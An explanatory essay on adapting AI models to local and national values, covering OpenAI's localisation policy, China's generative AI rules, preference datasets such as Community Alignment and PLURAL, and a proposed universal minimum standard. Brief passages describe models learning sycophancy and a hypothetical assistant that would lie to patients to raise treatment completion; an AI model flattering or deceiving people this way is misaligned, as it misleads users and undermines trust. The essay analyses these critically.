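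It is also technically difficult to tell users what a trained model has left out. If a filter deletes a paragraph because it breaks a rule, the software can record the deletion and tell the user. Further training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, without producing a list of what the model would otherwise have written. If a model has learned to mention the monarchy's achievements first and its critics briefly, it has not deleted any particular sentence. The developer can disclose this general policy in a notice, but can't easily identify what is missing from a single answer.

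Models do not always follow the Spec either. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied with it 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, 87%. If ChatGPT gave the required notices 87% of the time, users would not be told about roughly one omission in eight. The tests cover the whole Spec, not notices in particular, so the true rate could be much better or worse. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

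### China's rule on core socialist values

In China, the state defines by law which values an AI system should follow. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft that would have required AI-generated content to reflect core socialist values. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold those values and bars them from generating content that, among other things, incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

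The Chinese Communist Party lists twelve core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Many people who dislike the Party could accept nearly all of them. The list leaves open whether a chatbot that criticises one-party rule promotes democracy or undermines national unity, and in practice Chinese officials decide. Whoever interprets the values therefore has more influence over a chatbot's answers than the list does.

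The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model), and report to the authorities. The Measures also require providers to accept complaints and take steps to improve transparency, but they do not require a chatbot to tell users that it has left something out, or why.

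OpenAI's notice is therefore the clearest difference between the two approaches. The content they produce could be more similar than it first appears. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but another country could pass a similar law. The exception for legal compliance does not specify which laws count, or distinguish a law that forbids a statement from one that requires a favourable account of the ruling party. OpenAI could refuse to comply, arguing that such a law would make ChatGPT a tool of manipulation, and the red lines would support that refusal. But it would then have to decide that a recognised government's law does not deserve compliance, and localisation was supposed to leave that kind of judgement to the country.

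### The case for localisation

OpenAI's main argument is that only a few countries can develop the most capable models, known as frontier models. Albergotti puts the number at two, the United States and China, and notes that the UAE has tried for years to develop models that are good at Arabic and reflect its culture. Most other countries have fewer resources. If they can't adapt someone else's model, they must choose between a weaker model of their own and a foreign product whose defaults other people set. Those defaults are not neutral. *Culture in the Code* argues that "human" values in AI often turn out to be Western ones.

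A refusal by OpenAI might also achieve little, because a government could download an open model, whose parameters anyone can copy and modify, and train it to praise the monarchy with no red lines and no notices. Albergotti points out that dissidents can use open models too, by running them on their own computers and ignoring the official chatbot. Still, a company can justify almost any contract by arguing that somebody else would do it anyway. That argument is more persuasive if OpenAI's conditions change what governments do, but the consumer promises cannot do that while they are optional for governments.

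Localisation also gives a country less control than OpenAI's use of the phrase "sovereign AI" suggests. OpenAI's staff write the Spec and approve changes to it, and they have revised it at least three times since October 2025. A government that has built its school system around ChatGPT must accept the next revision or find another supplier. OpenAI's control protects users when a government wants something oppressive, but it is harder to defend when an elected government and an American company reasonably disagree, for example about how frankly a chatbot should discuss sex with 16-year-olds.

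The argument from scarcity also supports some kinds of localisation much better than others. A small country that cannot build a frontier model needs one that works well in its language, is accurate about its laws and can teach its curriculum. It does not need one to make its government's political views known, because the government can publish them under its own name.

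## Training one model on the preferences of several countries

A developer could learn local values from a country's people instead of its government, by asking them which answers they prefer and training a model on their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for this purpose, Community Alignment, which anyone can download. It records 233,319 choices between a language model's answers, made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most of the researchers work at Meta, the American company that owns Facebook.

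### How a model learns from choices

Suppose someone types "I'm struggling with a loss", an example from the paper. Answer X offers secular comfort and says that healing takes time, while answer Y offers comfort from the person's faith. A developer shows both answers to many people and records which one each prefers. In Community Alignment, people chose from four answers, so each choice yields three pairs in which the chosen answer is preferred to one of the others.

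The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, until its scores fit the recorded choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))

Here *r*(X) and *r*(Y) are the two scores. If they are equal, the formula predicts that half of people choose X. A gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Read in the other direction, if a share *p* of people chose X, the gap that fits best is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. (A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, applies the same formula but trains the language model on the pairs directly.)

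The formula gives each answer one score for everybody. A reward model without information about who is choosing therefore treats a disagreement between two groups as inconsistency in one person's choices.

### Why pooling favours the larger group

Imagine that 1,000 people from two groups choose between the two answers to the grieving person.

| | People | Prefer X (secular) | Prefer Y (religious) |
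|---|---|---|---|
| group A | 800 | 640 (80%) | 160 |
| group B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 180 |
| total | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 340 |

Pooled support for X is 66%, so the reward gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66. A model trained to maximise reward always gives X, which suits 66% of people but only 10% of group B. If the model gave each group the answer most of its members prefer, it would suit 640 people in group A and 180 in group B, or 82% of the total.

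Group B loses because it is small, even though its members agree with each other more than group A's do. Weighting the groups equally would not solve the problem. Support for X would then average 45% (from 80% and 10%), so the model would always give Y and suit only 34% of people. A reward model given each person's group could learn two separate gaps, 1.39 in favour of X for group A and 2.20 in favour of Y for group B.

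In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its original answers. If it originally gave X and Y equally often, in theory the odds of X after training are e^(0.66/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model gives X 66% of the time, matching the population. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, it gives X more than 99% of the time. The choice of β can therefore determine whether the model keeps giving a minority's preferred answer, though few people outside the company will ever hear about it.

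### Three aims for a model whose users disagree

In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims for such a model. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) lists them as Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a public regards as acceptable.

| Aim | What the model does | People who get the answer they prefer |
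|---|---|---|
| Overton: show the range of reasonable answers | gives X and Y together | everyone, but never on its own |
| steerable: adopt a chosen view | gives X to group A and Y to group B | 82% |
| distributional: match the population's spread of views | gives X 66% of the time and Y 34% | 55% on average |

An Overton answer includes every reasonable view, but a grieving person who wanted comfort gets a survey of opinions that doesn't show how common each one is. If she asks the model to send a single condolence card, a range of answers is no use. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and whether every preference deserves weight is a separate dispute.

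The steerable model does best in this example, but it fails the 160 people in group A who wanted Y and the 20 in group B who wanted X. It also needs information about who is asking. Someone has to choose the view it expresses, and when models are localised by agreement with governments, that person may not be the user.

A model that always gives X suits 66% of people, while the distributional model suits only 55% on average (0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55), because it leaves to chance whether each person gets her preferred answer. Matching the distribution of opinion makes more sense when a researcher wants to estimate what a population thinks, or when people worry that one view will vanish from millions of answers.

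Training a model on people's disagreements can help even when it must pick one answer. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke trained a model on 366 Indonesian moral dilemmas, each with votes from five citizens. The model scored 68.9% on new dilemmas when they used all five votes as separate training examples, compared with 65.1% when they used only the majority's answer.

### How narrow existing models' answers are

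Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with existing models' answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, in samples that matched the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each.

Three of those answers differed along a scale of values, with one at each end and one in the middle. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3. Most requests used one of two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values.

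In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so it doesn't show that the models' answers please only 41% of people. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other three answers, which gave people two chances to choose that side. That is a fair reason, but people may also have liked the default because it was clearer or more useful, and cared less about the values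 in it.

The narrow range of answers matters more for training than for satisfaction. Developers usually generate candidate answers by giving a model the same request several times, with some randomness. When Zhang and colleagues did this, on average across models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. If all four answers to the grieving person are secular, a religious participant cannot show what she wanted.

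To solve this, they asked one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values, so that it could make each different from the others. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither scale.

### Who made the choices

For Community Alignment itself, Llama 3.3 wrote the answers in this way, except that one of the four in each opening set was its default response. People chose among answers to both prepared prompts and ones they wrote themselves, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English, and people explained 44% of the choices in writing. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about them.

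The participants are less typical of their countries than the YouGov samples are. They all needed some English to read the instructions and write their explanations. In India, 69% were men and 82% had completed at least a post-secondary education. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, but they could not match education. The data leave out Hindi speakers who left school early and know no English, and the models may already fit the values of such users worst.

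Pooling all these choices would also require deciding how to weight them. Indians are a third of the participants but about two thirds of the five countries' combined population, while France and Italy together supply more than a quarter of the participants. The majority could differ depending on whether every participant, every citizen or every country counts equally.

### What the training changed

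Zhang and colleagues tested their method of producing answers in an experiment that did not use the choices in Community Alignment. They took about 6,000 requests from PRISM, an earlier dataset, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the answer that best fitted a given value. They then trained two Llama models on these picks and had GPT-4o judge whether each trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's. A result of 50% means that training made no difference.

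The table gives the results for the larger Llama model after training with DPO.

| Value to learn | One model asked repeatedly | Answers from 21 models | One model writing four different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Varied answers clearly helped, but using 21 models instead of one made little difference. GPT-4o both chose the answers and graded the results, and its choices didn't conflict the way those of two groups of people do. The experiment shows that a model can learn a value if the data contain examples of it, but not that a model trained on the choices of real people in five countries would serve them all.

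In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the Community Alignment dataset, one country at a time. Training on Indian participants' choices moved the model's answers moderately closer to India's values, but training on Brazilian participants' choices brought no such gain for Brazil. This comparison is a little unfair to the dataset, because participants chose the answers they personally liked, whereas Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely the model matched a national average.

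### Written principles instead of choices

An earlier method, Collective Constitutional AI, used rules proposed by the public. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The two organisations turned the statements with broad support into a written constitution, had an AI system judge which answers followed it better, and trained a model on those judgements.

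A written principle is much more intelligible than a reward model. Someone who dislikes how the chatbot behaves can read the constitution and object to a particular sentence, whereas a reward model outputs only a score. But selecting principles with broad support tends to leave out the questions that most divide groups. Nearly everyone could support a principle that the chatbot should be compassionate, but that principle would not settle whether to give the grieving person answer X or answer Y.

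### Turning a survey into training data

Community Alignment covers only five countries because recruiting and checking participants is slow and expensive. Agarwal and colleagues avoided most of that work by starting from the Integrated Values Survey, which has interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries and gave their survey answers to language models. For each group of related questions, a model invented five dilemmas that the person might face, with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that went against them. The result, PLURAL, has roughly 500,000 examples according to the paper. (That seems high, since 2,000 people with 41 groups of questions and five dilemmas each would make 410,000.)

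To test the data, the researchers trained separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each version's answers to 900 dilemmas with its country's scores on nine scales from GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Simply telling the model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. The training did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge.

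People noticed the difference too. Agarwal and colleagues showed evaluators in three countries pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the trained version, and asked which was more typical of their country's values. The evaluators chose the trained version 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the dilemmas where the two versions differed most, so the difference would be harder to see in everyday use.

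This comes close to the test of local values that the surveys of trust lacked. However, the evaluators said which answer was typical and were not asked which one they would trust. A Brazilian who disagrees with most of her compatriots might recognise the typical answer and trust it less.

The trained versions also differed from each other much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real scores. Agarwal and colleagues kept 30% when they trained the model only to imitate the preferred replies, without DPO, so the training method seems to cause part of the loss. The models changed more on some scales than others, and hardly at all on equality between men and women, perhaps because their earlier safety training counteracted the new training. The dataset reproduces people's survey answers, including the view that men have more right to a job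 than women.

Training a separate version for each country avoids pooling their preferences, but a single model can also keep them apart if the prompt identifies the country. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke trained one model on Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan questions, naming the country's context in the prompt. It answered 87.3% of the Sri Lankan questions as local people had, compared with 83.4% for a version trained only on the Sri Lankan data. The model apparently benefited from training on the other two countries' questions because it had only 203 Sri Lankan questions to learn from.

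### Whether tests of cultural values can be trusted

Many studies measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the results can depend heavily on the layout. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, reversed the order of the options, and varied whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries' answers was 0.114, and changing the layout often moved a model's answers by more than that. A model could therefore appear to share one country's values in one layout and another country's in another.

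Khan and colleagues tested a claim by other researchers that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries. Its answers produced a ranking when it had to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. This undermines the claim that the ranking reveals a deep bias, although a defender could reply that the neutral option merely let the model avoid the question.

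Asking a model to answer as a person from a given country did not work well either. When Khan and colleagues tried this for 15 countries, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between people in different countries. It was still nearly twice as large when a program optimised the prompts. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also reports that models portray different countries as very similar to each other and markedly different from how they really are.

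The best reply to this criticism is to stop using questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues cite the criticism and judge what models write in response to ordinary requests. Agarwal and colleagues also used open dilemmas and gave every version of the model the same ones, so a change of layout cannot explain why the trained versions did better. They used human evaluators as a further check. But open answers need a judge, which is usually another language model. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels for 80% to 91% of the survey answers, depending on the language and the scale. Agarwal and colleagues compared their judge's scores only with those of other models and relied on earlier work for the comparison with people. Khan and colleagues don't think that cultural tests are worthless, and they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to disprove their own results.

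Answers can change even when a test is reliable. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the models in Hindi, some answers moved towards traditional and survival values. This shift might be noise or an adaptation that many Hindi speakers would welcome. To find out, researchers would have to compare the Hindi answers with what Hindi speakers prefer.

Questionnaires may also be a poor guide to people's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in value questionnaires and stated which values mattered most in more than 6,000 concrete situations, such as conflicts within a family. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted those priorities. This is a problem for PLURAL, which starts from survey answers and relies on language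 models to guess how each person would apply them.

Yao and colleagues also object to inferring values from choices between answers, because people may pick an answer for its fluency or accuracy, and two people can reach the same conclusion from different values. Where people explained their choices in writing, as some did in Community Alignment, the explanations address part of this objection.

### Whether a country is the right unit

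Country-by-country training helps only if countries have different majorities. In the invented example, it raised the share of satisfied people from 66% to 82% because most of group B wanted Y. If both groups had split 66 to 34 in the same direction, treating them separately would not have raised the share.

On everyday requests, real countries look more like this second case. Zhang and colleagues found large differences in preferences within each of the five countries, but the Inglehart–Welzel scales did not explain the differences between countries. An American who wants a traditional answer may therefore have more in common with many Indians than with her neighbour, and a single American version of the model would not suit her.

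Agarwal and colleagues found that a simple program could use a person's survey answers to tell which of five countries she came from 89% of the time. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result despite the apparent conflict, partly because the survey covers moral and religious questions, while Zhang and colleagues asked about things like travel and writing. Small differences also add up over many questions. Suppose that for each of 41 statements, 60% of people in one country agree and 40% in another do, and that answers to different statements are independent. A program that counts how often someone agrees would identify her country about 90% of the time, but a prediction of her answer to a single question based on her country would be wrong 40% of the time.

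The choice of questions can therefore make countries look more or less different. Yao and colleagues kept only situations that participants rated as culturally distinctive. This suits their purpose but will tend to show larger differences than everyday use would. Even so, they found that drawing on only some subgroups of a community shifted the estimate of its values, so they recruited people from different regions of China and different ethnic groups in Singapore.

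Models might suit people better if they were matched to smaller communities instead of countries. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model read a profile of a community and picked which of about four comments the community's members would like best. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers. GPT-4o picked out the right community from its members' votes 84% of the time, but predicted their favourite comment only 39% of the time.

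These models are no longer the most capable, and newer ones may do better. Reddit votes are also a rough measure of values, since people vote for jokes and for whatever was posted first. But even a better model would have difficulty with small groups, because they produce less data to learn from. To serve these groups, a model must also infer that a user belongs to one. For a member of a religious or sexual minority in a hostile country, that inference could be more dangerous than an answer written for the majority.

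The model could also ask the grieving person whether she would like a religious answer. It wouldn't have to guess her country or faith, and this approach would serve the 180 people whom group-by-group training leaves out. But Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences aren't always enough, because what is appropriate often depends on shared expectations. If she wants to know what to say at a neighbour's funeral, her own taste matters less than what the other mourners will think is respectful.

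## The proposal for one minimum standard with local variation above it

Training a model on people's choices makes sense only if their preferences are worth copying. In the June 2026 workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue that many are not worth copying. They want every AI system to meet the same minimum standard everywhere and to adapt to local values only above that standard.

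### The case against copying preferences

Kazeev and Phan start from goals that most developers share. People say they want accurate answers, but when they choose between two answers, they often prefer the one that agrees with them. A model trained on such choices learns to flatter its users, a fault known as sycophancy. Raters without expert knowledge also judge answers by fluency, confidence and length, so they can prefer a polished legal answer to a correct one. Because developers already try to train sycophancy out of their models, Kazeev and Phan infer that the field accepts, at least in practice, that AI should not copy every common preference.

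Many widely held values are harmful. *Position* cites UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries. A developer trying to represent everyone's values would have to either let the model endorse such views where they are common or overrule them and admit to having its own standard.

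The evidence on corruption is weaker. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten survey respondents said people commonly get jobs through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan treat this as a sign of what the majority values, but someone who says nepotism is common may hate it. A better sign is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

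Kazeev and Phan also describe a vicious circle in which officials favour their relatives, people who play fair lose out, and favouritism comes to seem normal, which keeps the system going. They argue that an AI that gave fluent advice on getting hired this way would help the system last longer. This is plausible, but their evidence is historical, and they have no experiment on AI to support it. For example, researchers find lower trust today among descendants of Africans who were heavily exposed to the slave trade. Such findings show that values can outlast the events that shaped them, but not how much difference a chatbot's advice would make.

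### Competence within three limits

The proposed minimum standard requires competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, is the goal, and the other three limit how a system may pursue it. The system should give the answer that best solves the problem within those limits. Refusing to answer always stays within them but solves nothing, so it is a last resort.

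The difference between a goal and a limit matters because a system judged only by results could learn to deceive people for their own good. Suppose a treatment works for four patients in ten. If an AI assistant tells patients this, 60 out of 100 complete the treatment. If it claims the treatment works for nearly everyone, 75 do. An assistant that maximises completed treatments, at one point each, will lie. It will still lie if its developer subtracts 10 points for dishonesty, because lying then scores 65 and honesty scores 60. A strict limit rules out the lie however many more patients it would persuade.

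Kazeev and Phan want to check each part against something other than public opinion.

| Part | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| competence | results that the evaluators specified in advance, such as whether a patient recovers |
| accuracy | the facts, including whether forecasts come true |
| honesty | whether the confidence a model expresses matches the probabilities it computes |
| lawfulness | whether rules apply predictably and to everyone alike |

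The limits are looser than they look. Kazeev and Phan admit that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so they settle for a standard of integrity higher than that of the surrounding society. The model may write a persuasive pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial, and it may never assert something it computes to be false. But if the standard for spin depends on the surrounding society, that part of the minimum will vary from place to place.

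### Where values may vary

Above the minimum, *Position* allows two kinds of variation. The simpler kind concerns language, formality, dietary assumptions and missing context. A user who asks "Is this contract enforceable?" needs an answer for her own country, and a model that assumes American law will get it wrong. (Kazeev and Phan make one exception to local custom, presumably in jest, for imperial units.)

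The other kind concerns real conflicts between values, such as individual freedom against duty to the group, or economic growth against conservation. A conflict qualifies if no external benchmark shows that one side is correct and a model can adopt either side without violating the minimum standard. Kazeev and Phan think most everyday disagreements qualify. They even regard a model's advice as incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age.

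The proposal ends with four commitments. Researchers should train and test models on outcomes instead of approval. Alignment teams should train for the minimum first and adapt to local values afterwards. They should also check that local versions still meet the minimum for every subgroup, and publish numbered versions of the minimum with reasons that outsiders can challenge. Policymakers should support adapting language and context but resist pressure to adapt AI to values that violate the minimum. The fourth commitment, for everyone, is the vaguer aim of making AI a better version of ourselves.

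### Disagreement, relativism and pluralism

People often defend local values by pointing out that societies disagree about morality. Relativism goes further, claiming that a moral standard can be correct only relative to a community. A value pluralist, by contrast, may think it equally reasonable for a society to put family loyalty or personal freedom first, and still hold that torturing prisoners is wrong everywhere. A minimum standard with local variation fits pluralism well, but a relativist has no reason to accept the minimum as correct for everyone.

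A question can have a correct answer even when people disagree about it. Most people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, but the true number does not depend on their guesses. A relativist can reply that a count would settle that question, whereas moral disputes often survive when both sides agree on the facts. This argument is stronger than an appeal to disagreement alone, but it is not decisive, because a dispute can also persist when one side benefits from its view.

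Relativism, even if true, would not support local adaptation. "Companies should respect each community's values" is itself a standard for everyone. A relativist could not call it correct for a company whose own community believes in spreading its values.

Gabriel argued that even a correct standard needs people's acceptance. Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people accept the same principles for different reasons. He contrasted it with a truce, such as the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, which either side would have ended if it had become strong enough. A government that accepts a foreign company's minimum standard only because it has no other supplier has agreed to a truce.

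Kazeev and Phan defend their minimum differently, claiming that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They compare these to Rawls's "primary goods", things anyone would want whatever their plans in life. But they also say that corrupt elites depend on manipulated facts and selective rules. The minimum would frustrate these elites' goals, so usefulness alone gives them no reason to support it.

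### Six objections and the problem of unjust laws

*Position* answers six objections, and it deals with three of them fairly quickly:

- **Regulation.** International principles and the EU's AI Act call for AI that respects human values. Kazeev and Phan reply that these texts ask for safety, rights and transparency, and do not tell developers to reproduce public opinion.
- **Theory of institutions.** The argument leans on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that countries fail when a small elite designs institutions to enrich itself. Geography or ideas may matter as much. The reply is that copying a harmful preference into AI would help it last, whatever caused it.
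- **Idealised preferences.** In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which means aligning AI with what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. Kazeev and Phan answer that developers can test for accuracy today but cannot yet work out what an idealised humanity would want.

Kazeev and Phan give a weaker reply to the objection about commercial pressure, which is that users may leave an honest assistant for a flattering one. They respond that companies already regard flattery as a defect and that expectations change over time. This explains why a company might want to reduce flattery, but not how it would keep its customers if a rival did nothing.

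A harder objection is that the minimum itself comes from one culture, the European Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that they argue from within a tradition. They respond that each part of the minimum can be checked against something external, whereas the only way to find out what people think about gender roles is to ask them.

That distinction helps with accuracy, but a value can be measurable without deserving priority. Suppose a family asks a doctor not to tell their dying mother her diagnosis. An observer can establish whether the doctor deceived her, but this doesn't settle whether honesty should outrank the family's wish. Someone also has to choose which outcomes to pursue. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that an education policy could aim at earnings, independence or civic unity, and they leave that choice to the user or to local debate.

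The minimum also leaves out values that the case for it relies on. Kazeev and Phan want AI never to endorse caste segregation or domestic violence, but neither harm nor equality appears in its four parts. Parents may legally hit their children at home in over 130 jurisdictions. A model could accurately describe the evidence of harm and still advise a father who considers such punishment his duty. *Position* says that separate safety rules against lawful but harmful answers would remain. Those rules, like OpenAI's red-line principles, would then have to prevent many of the harmful answers that the minimum allows, and somebody would have to justify them too.

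On democratic legitimacy, Kazeev and Phan point out that majorities have often supported discrimination and a fair procedure can produce a bad rule. Their best reply is that preference training is not democratic either, because it follows the preferences of whoever a company paid to rate answers. A published minimum at least gives critics a text to challenge, though that doesn't mean they can change it. Kazeev and Phan say their plan needs no new institution because benchmarks, auditors and safety institutes already govern these goals in practice, but the public elects none of them.

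The last difficulty is that requiring "lawfulness" could mean requiring whatever the local law says. Kazeev and Phan try to avoid this by defining lawfulness as support for the rule of law, under which rules are predictable and bind everyone, including the state. A model should not fabricate evidence, arrange bribes or help people evade the courts, but it need not carry out every lawful request. If a law requires it to leave something out, it should read the law narrowly and disclose the omission. It should refuse to discuss a topic if the law requires it to say something false about it. If the law also forbids silence, the developer must obey or leave the market.

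These answers cover laws about speech, but many unjust laws don't force anyone to say something false. A state could enforce a ban on same-sex relationships predictably against everyone. If a man there asks how to meet his partner without attracting the police, the model has to decide whether answering would be helping him evade the law. Kazeev and Phan remark that most lawbreaking is selfish and not a protest against injustice, which is probably true but doesn't help the model decide how to answer him.

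### How 14 experts read the same principles

The interview study *Lost in Translation*, published in August 2026, raises another problem, which is that people who agree on the words in a minimum standard might still understand them differently. Ozioma Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in ten countries: Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. All worked on or studied AI and knew a particular culture well. The team had identified 62 suitable people, of whom 17 agreed to take part. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked each expert to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

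The experts did not reject these values, but often gave them meanings that official frameworks miss:

- **Privacy** could belong to a family or community. One expert, speaking of Māori culture, said that people there talk about "us" and not "I". Privacy laws that recognise only individuals cannot protect a group's interest in its own information.
- **Fairness** meant access and representation more than equal results. A system that treats all its users alike is still unfair to people without electricity or a fast connection.
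- **Bias** meant more than unbalanced data. Several experts saw it as a continuation of colonial rule, with outsiders deciding which values count as good.

Local institutions also affected these readings. One expert complained that social media companies enforce their own rules on nudity in a place where perceptions and laws differ.

Technical explanations often failed to satisfy people. One expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain and became uncomfortable about sharing their data when nobody could tell them. The experts wanted people to be able to question a decision and trace where it came from, with explanations in local languages that draw on everyday experience. They also wanted communities to control their own data and help design the systems. But one expert said users of a convenient tool don't really care how it works, so the demand for explanation was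 not universal even within this small group.

The study is better at showing what these principles can mean than at showing how whole cultures differ. No country had more than three participants, so a difference between two experts could be personal rather than cultural. The question also invited cultural answers, because someone asked to define privacy "based on your cultural context" is unlikely to reply that it means the same everywhere. Oguine and colleagues say their findings do not represent the participants' cultures and recommend further research with non-experts.

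Kazeev and Phan define their terms and propose tests for them, which they could argue leaves less room for local readings. But a precise definition does this by choosing one reading over the others. For example, a test of honesty that compares a model's stated confidence with its computed probabilities does not show whether the farmers can check the forecast. Oguine and colleagues want communities to help write the definitions, with real authority over the result. They leave open how to reconcile this with universal human rights, which is the problem that a minimum standard is supposed to solve.

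### Whether alignment puts values into machines

Both sides of this dispute assume that somebody must choose values for AI. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, argued in his essay for the magazine, *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, that no single set of values would suit everyone. He contrasted Silicon Valley's individualism with the Chinese idea of a person embedded in a community, and said that France and the United States differ too. He concluded that aligning AI with "universal values" must above all mean recognising that people's beliefs differ.

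The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that this misunderstood alignment, in a reply that Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said that nobody he knows in the field wants to install one set of values. He considers "putting in values" a mistake, because they are very hard to get right and an error could be catastrophic. He thinks machines should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while remaining uncertain about their predictions. In principle, a machine could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

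To show that this respects differences between cultures, Russell imagined a simple AI that maximises the sum of everyone's satisfaction. If an action affected only Chinese people or only Americans, that group's preferences would decide it. Actions that affected both would require trade-offs, whoever made the decision.

But adding up satisfaction is itself a moral theory, and many people reject it. Russell also says that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief "every time", which a sum cannot guarantee. If a death counts as a loss of a million units of satisfaction and each believer gains one unit from it, the killing raises the total once there are more than a million believers. To protect the victim every time, Russell would need a fixed limit on what the machine may do, which would itself be a minimum standard.

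His proposal avoids part of the case against preferences. Sycophancy comes from rewarding the answer someone likes at the moment, whereas a good prediction of the life that person would prefer might include hearing unwelcome truths. The proposal does less to address Gabriel's worry that deprived people learn to ask for little.

### Two positions in between

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) accept some common values but want many institutions to decide how AI should apply them. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that AI should not only avoid harm but also help people live well, and that respecting different ideas of a good life does not require relativism. Developers could start from values that recur across many cultures, such as safety, relationships, personal agency and taking part in a moral community.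 Individuals and communities would then choose their own goals and adapt their own models.

The values on this list are closer to people's reasons for objecting to domestic violence than competence and accuracy are. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that some traditions rank these values below stability or authority, and that no list comes from a neutral standpoint. They accept that somebody has to choose when values truly conflict, but are less clear about what should happen when a community's choice conflicts with a member's.

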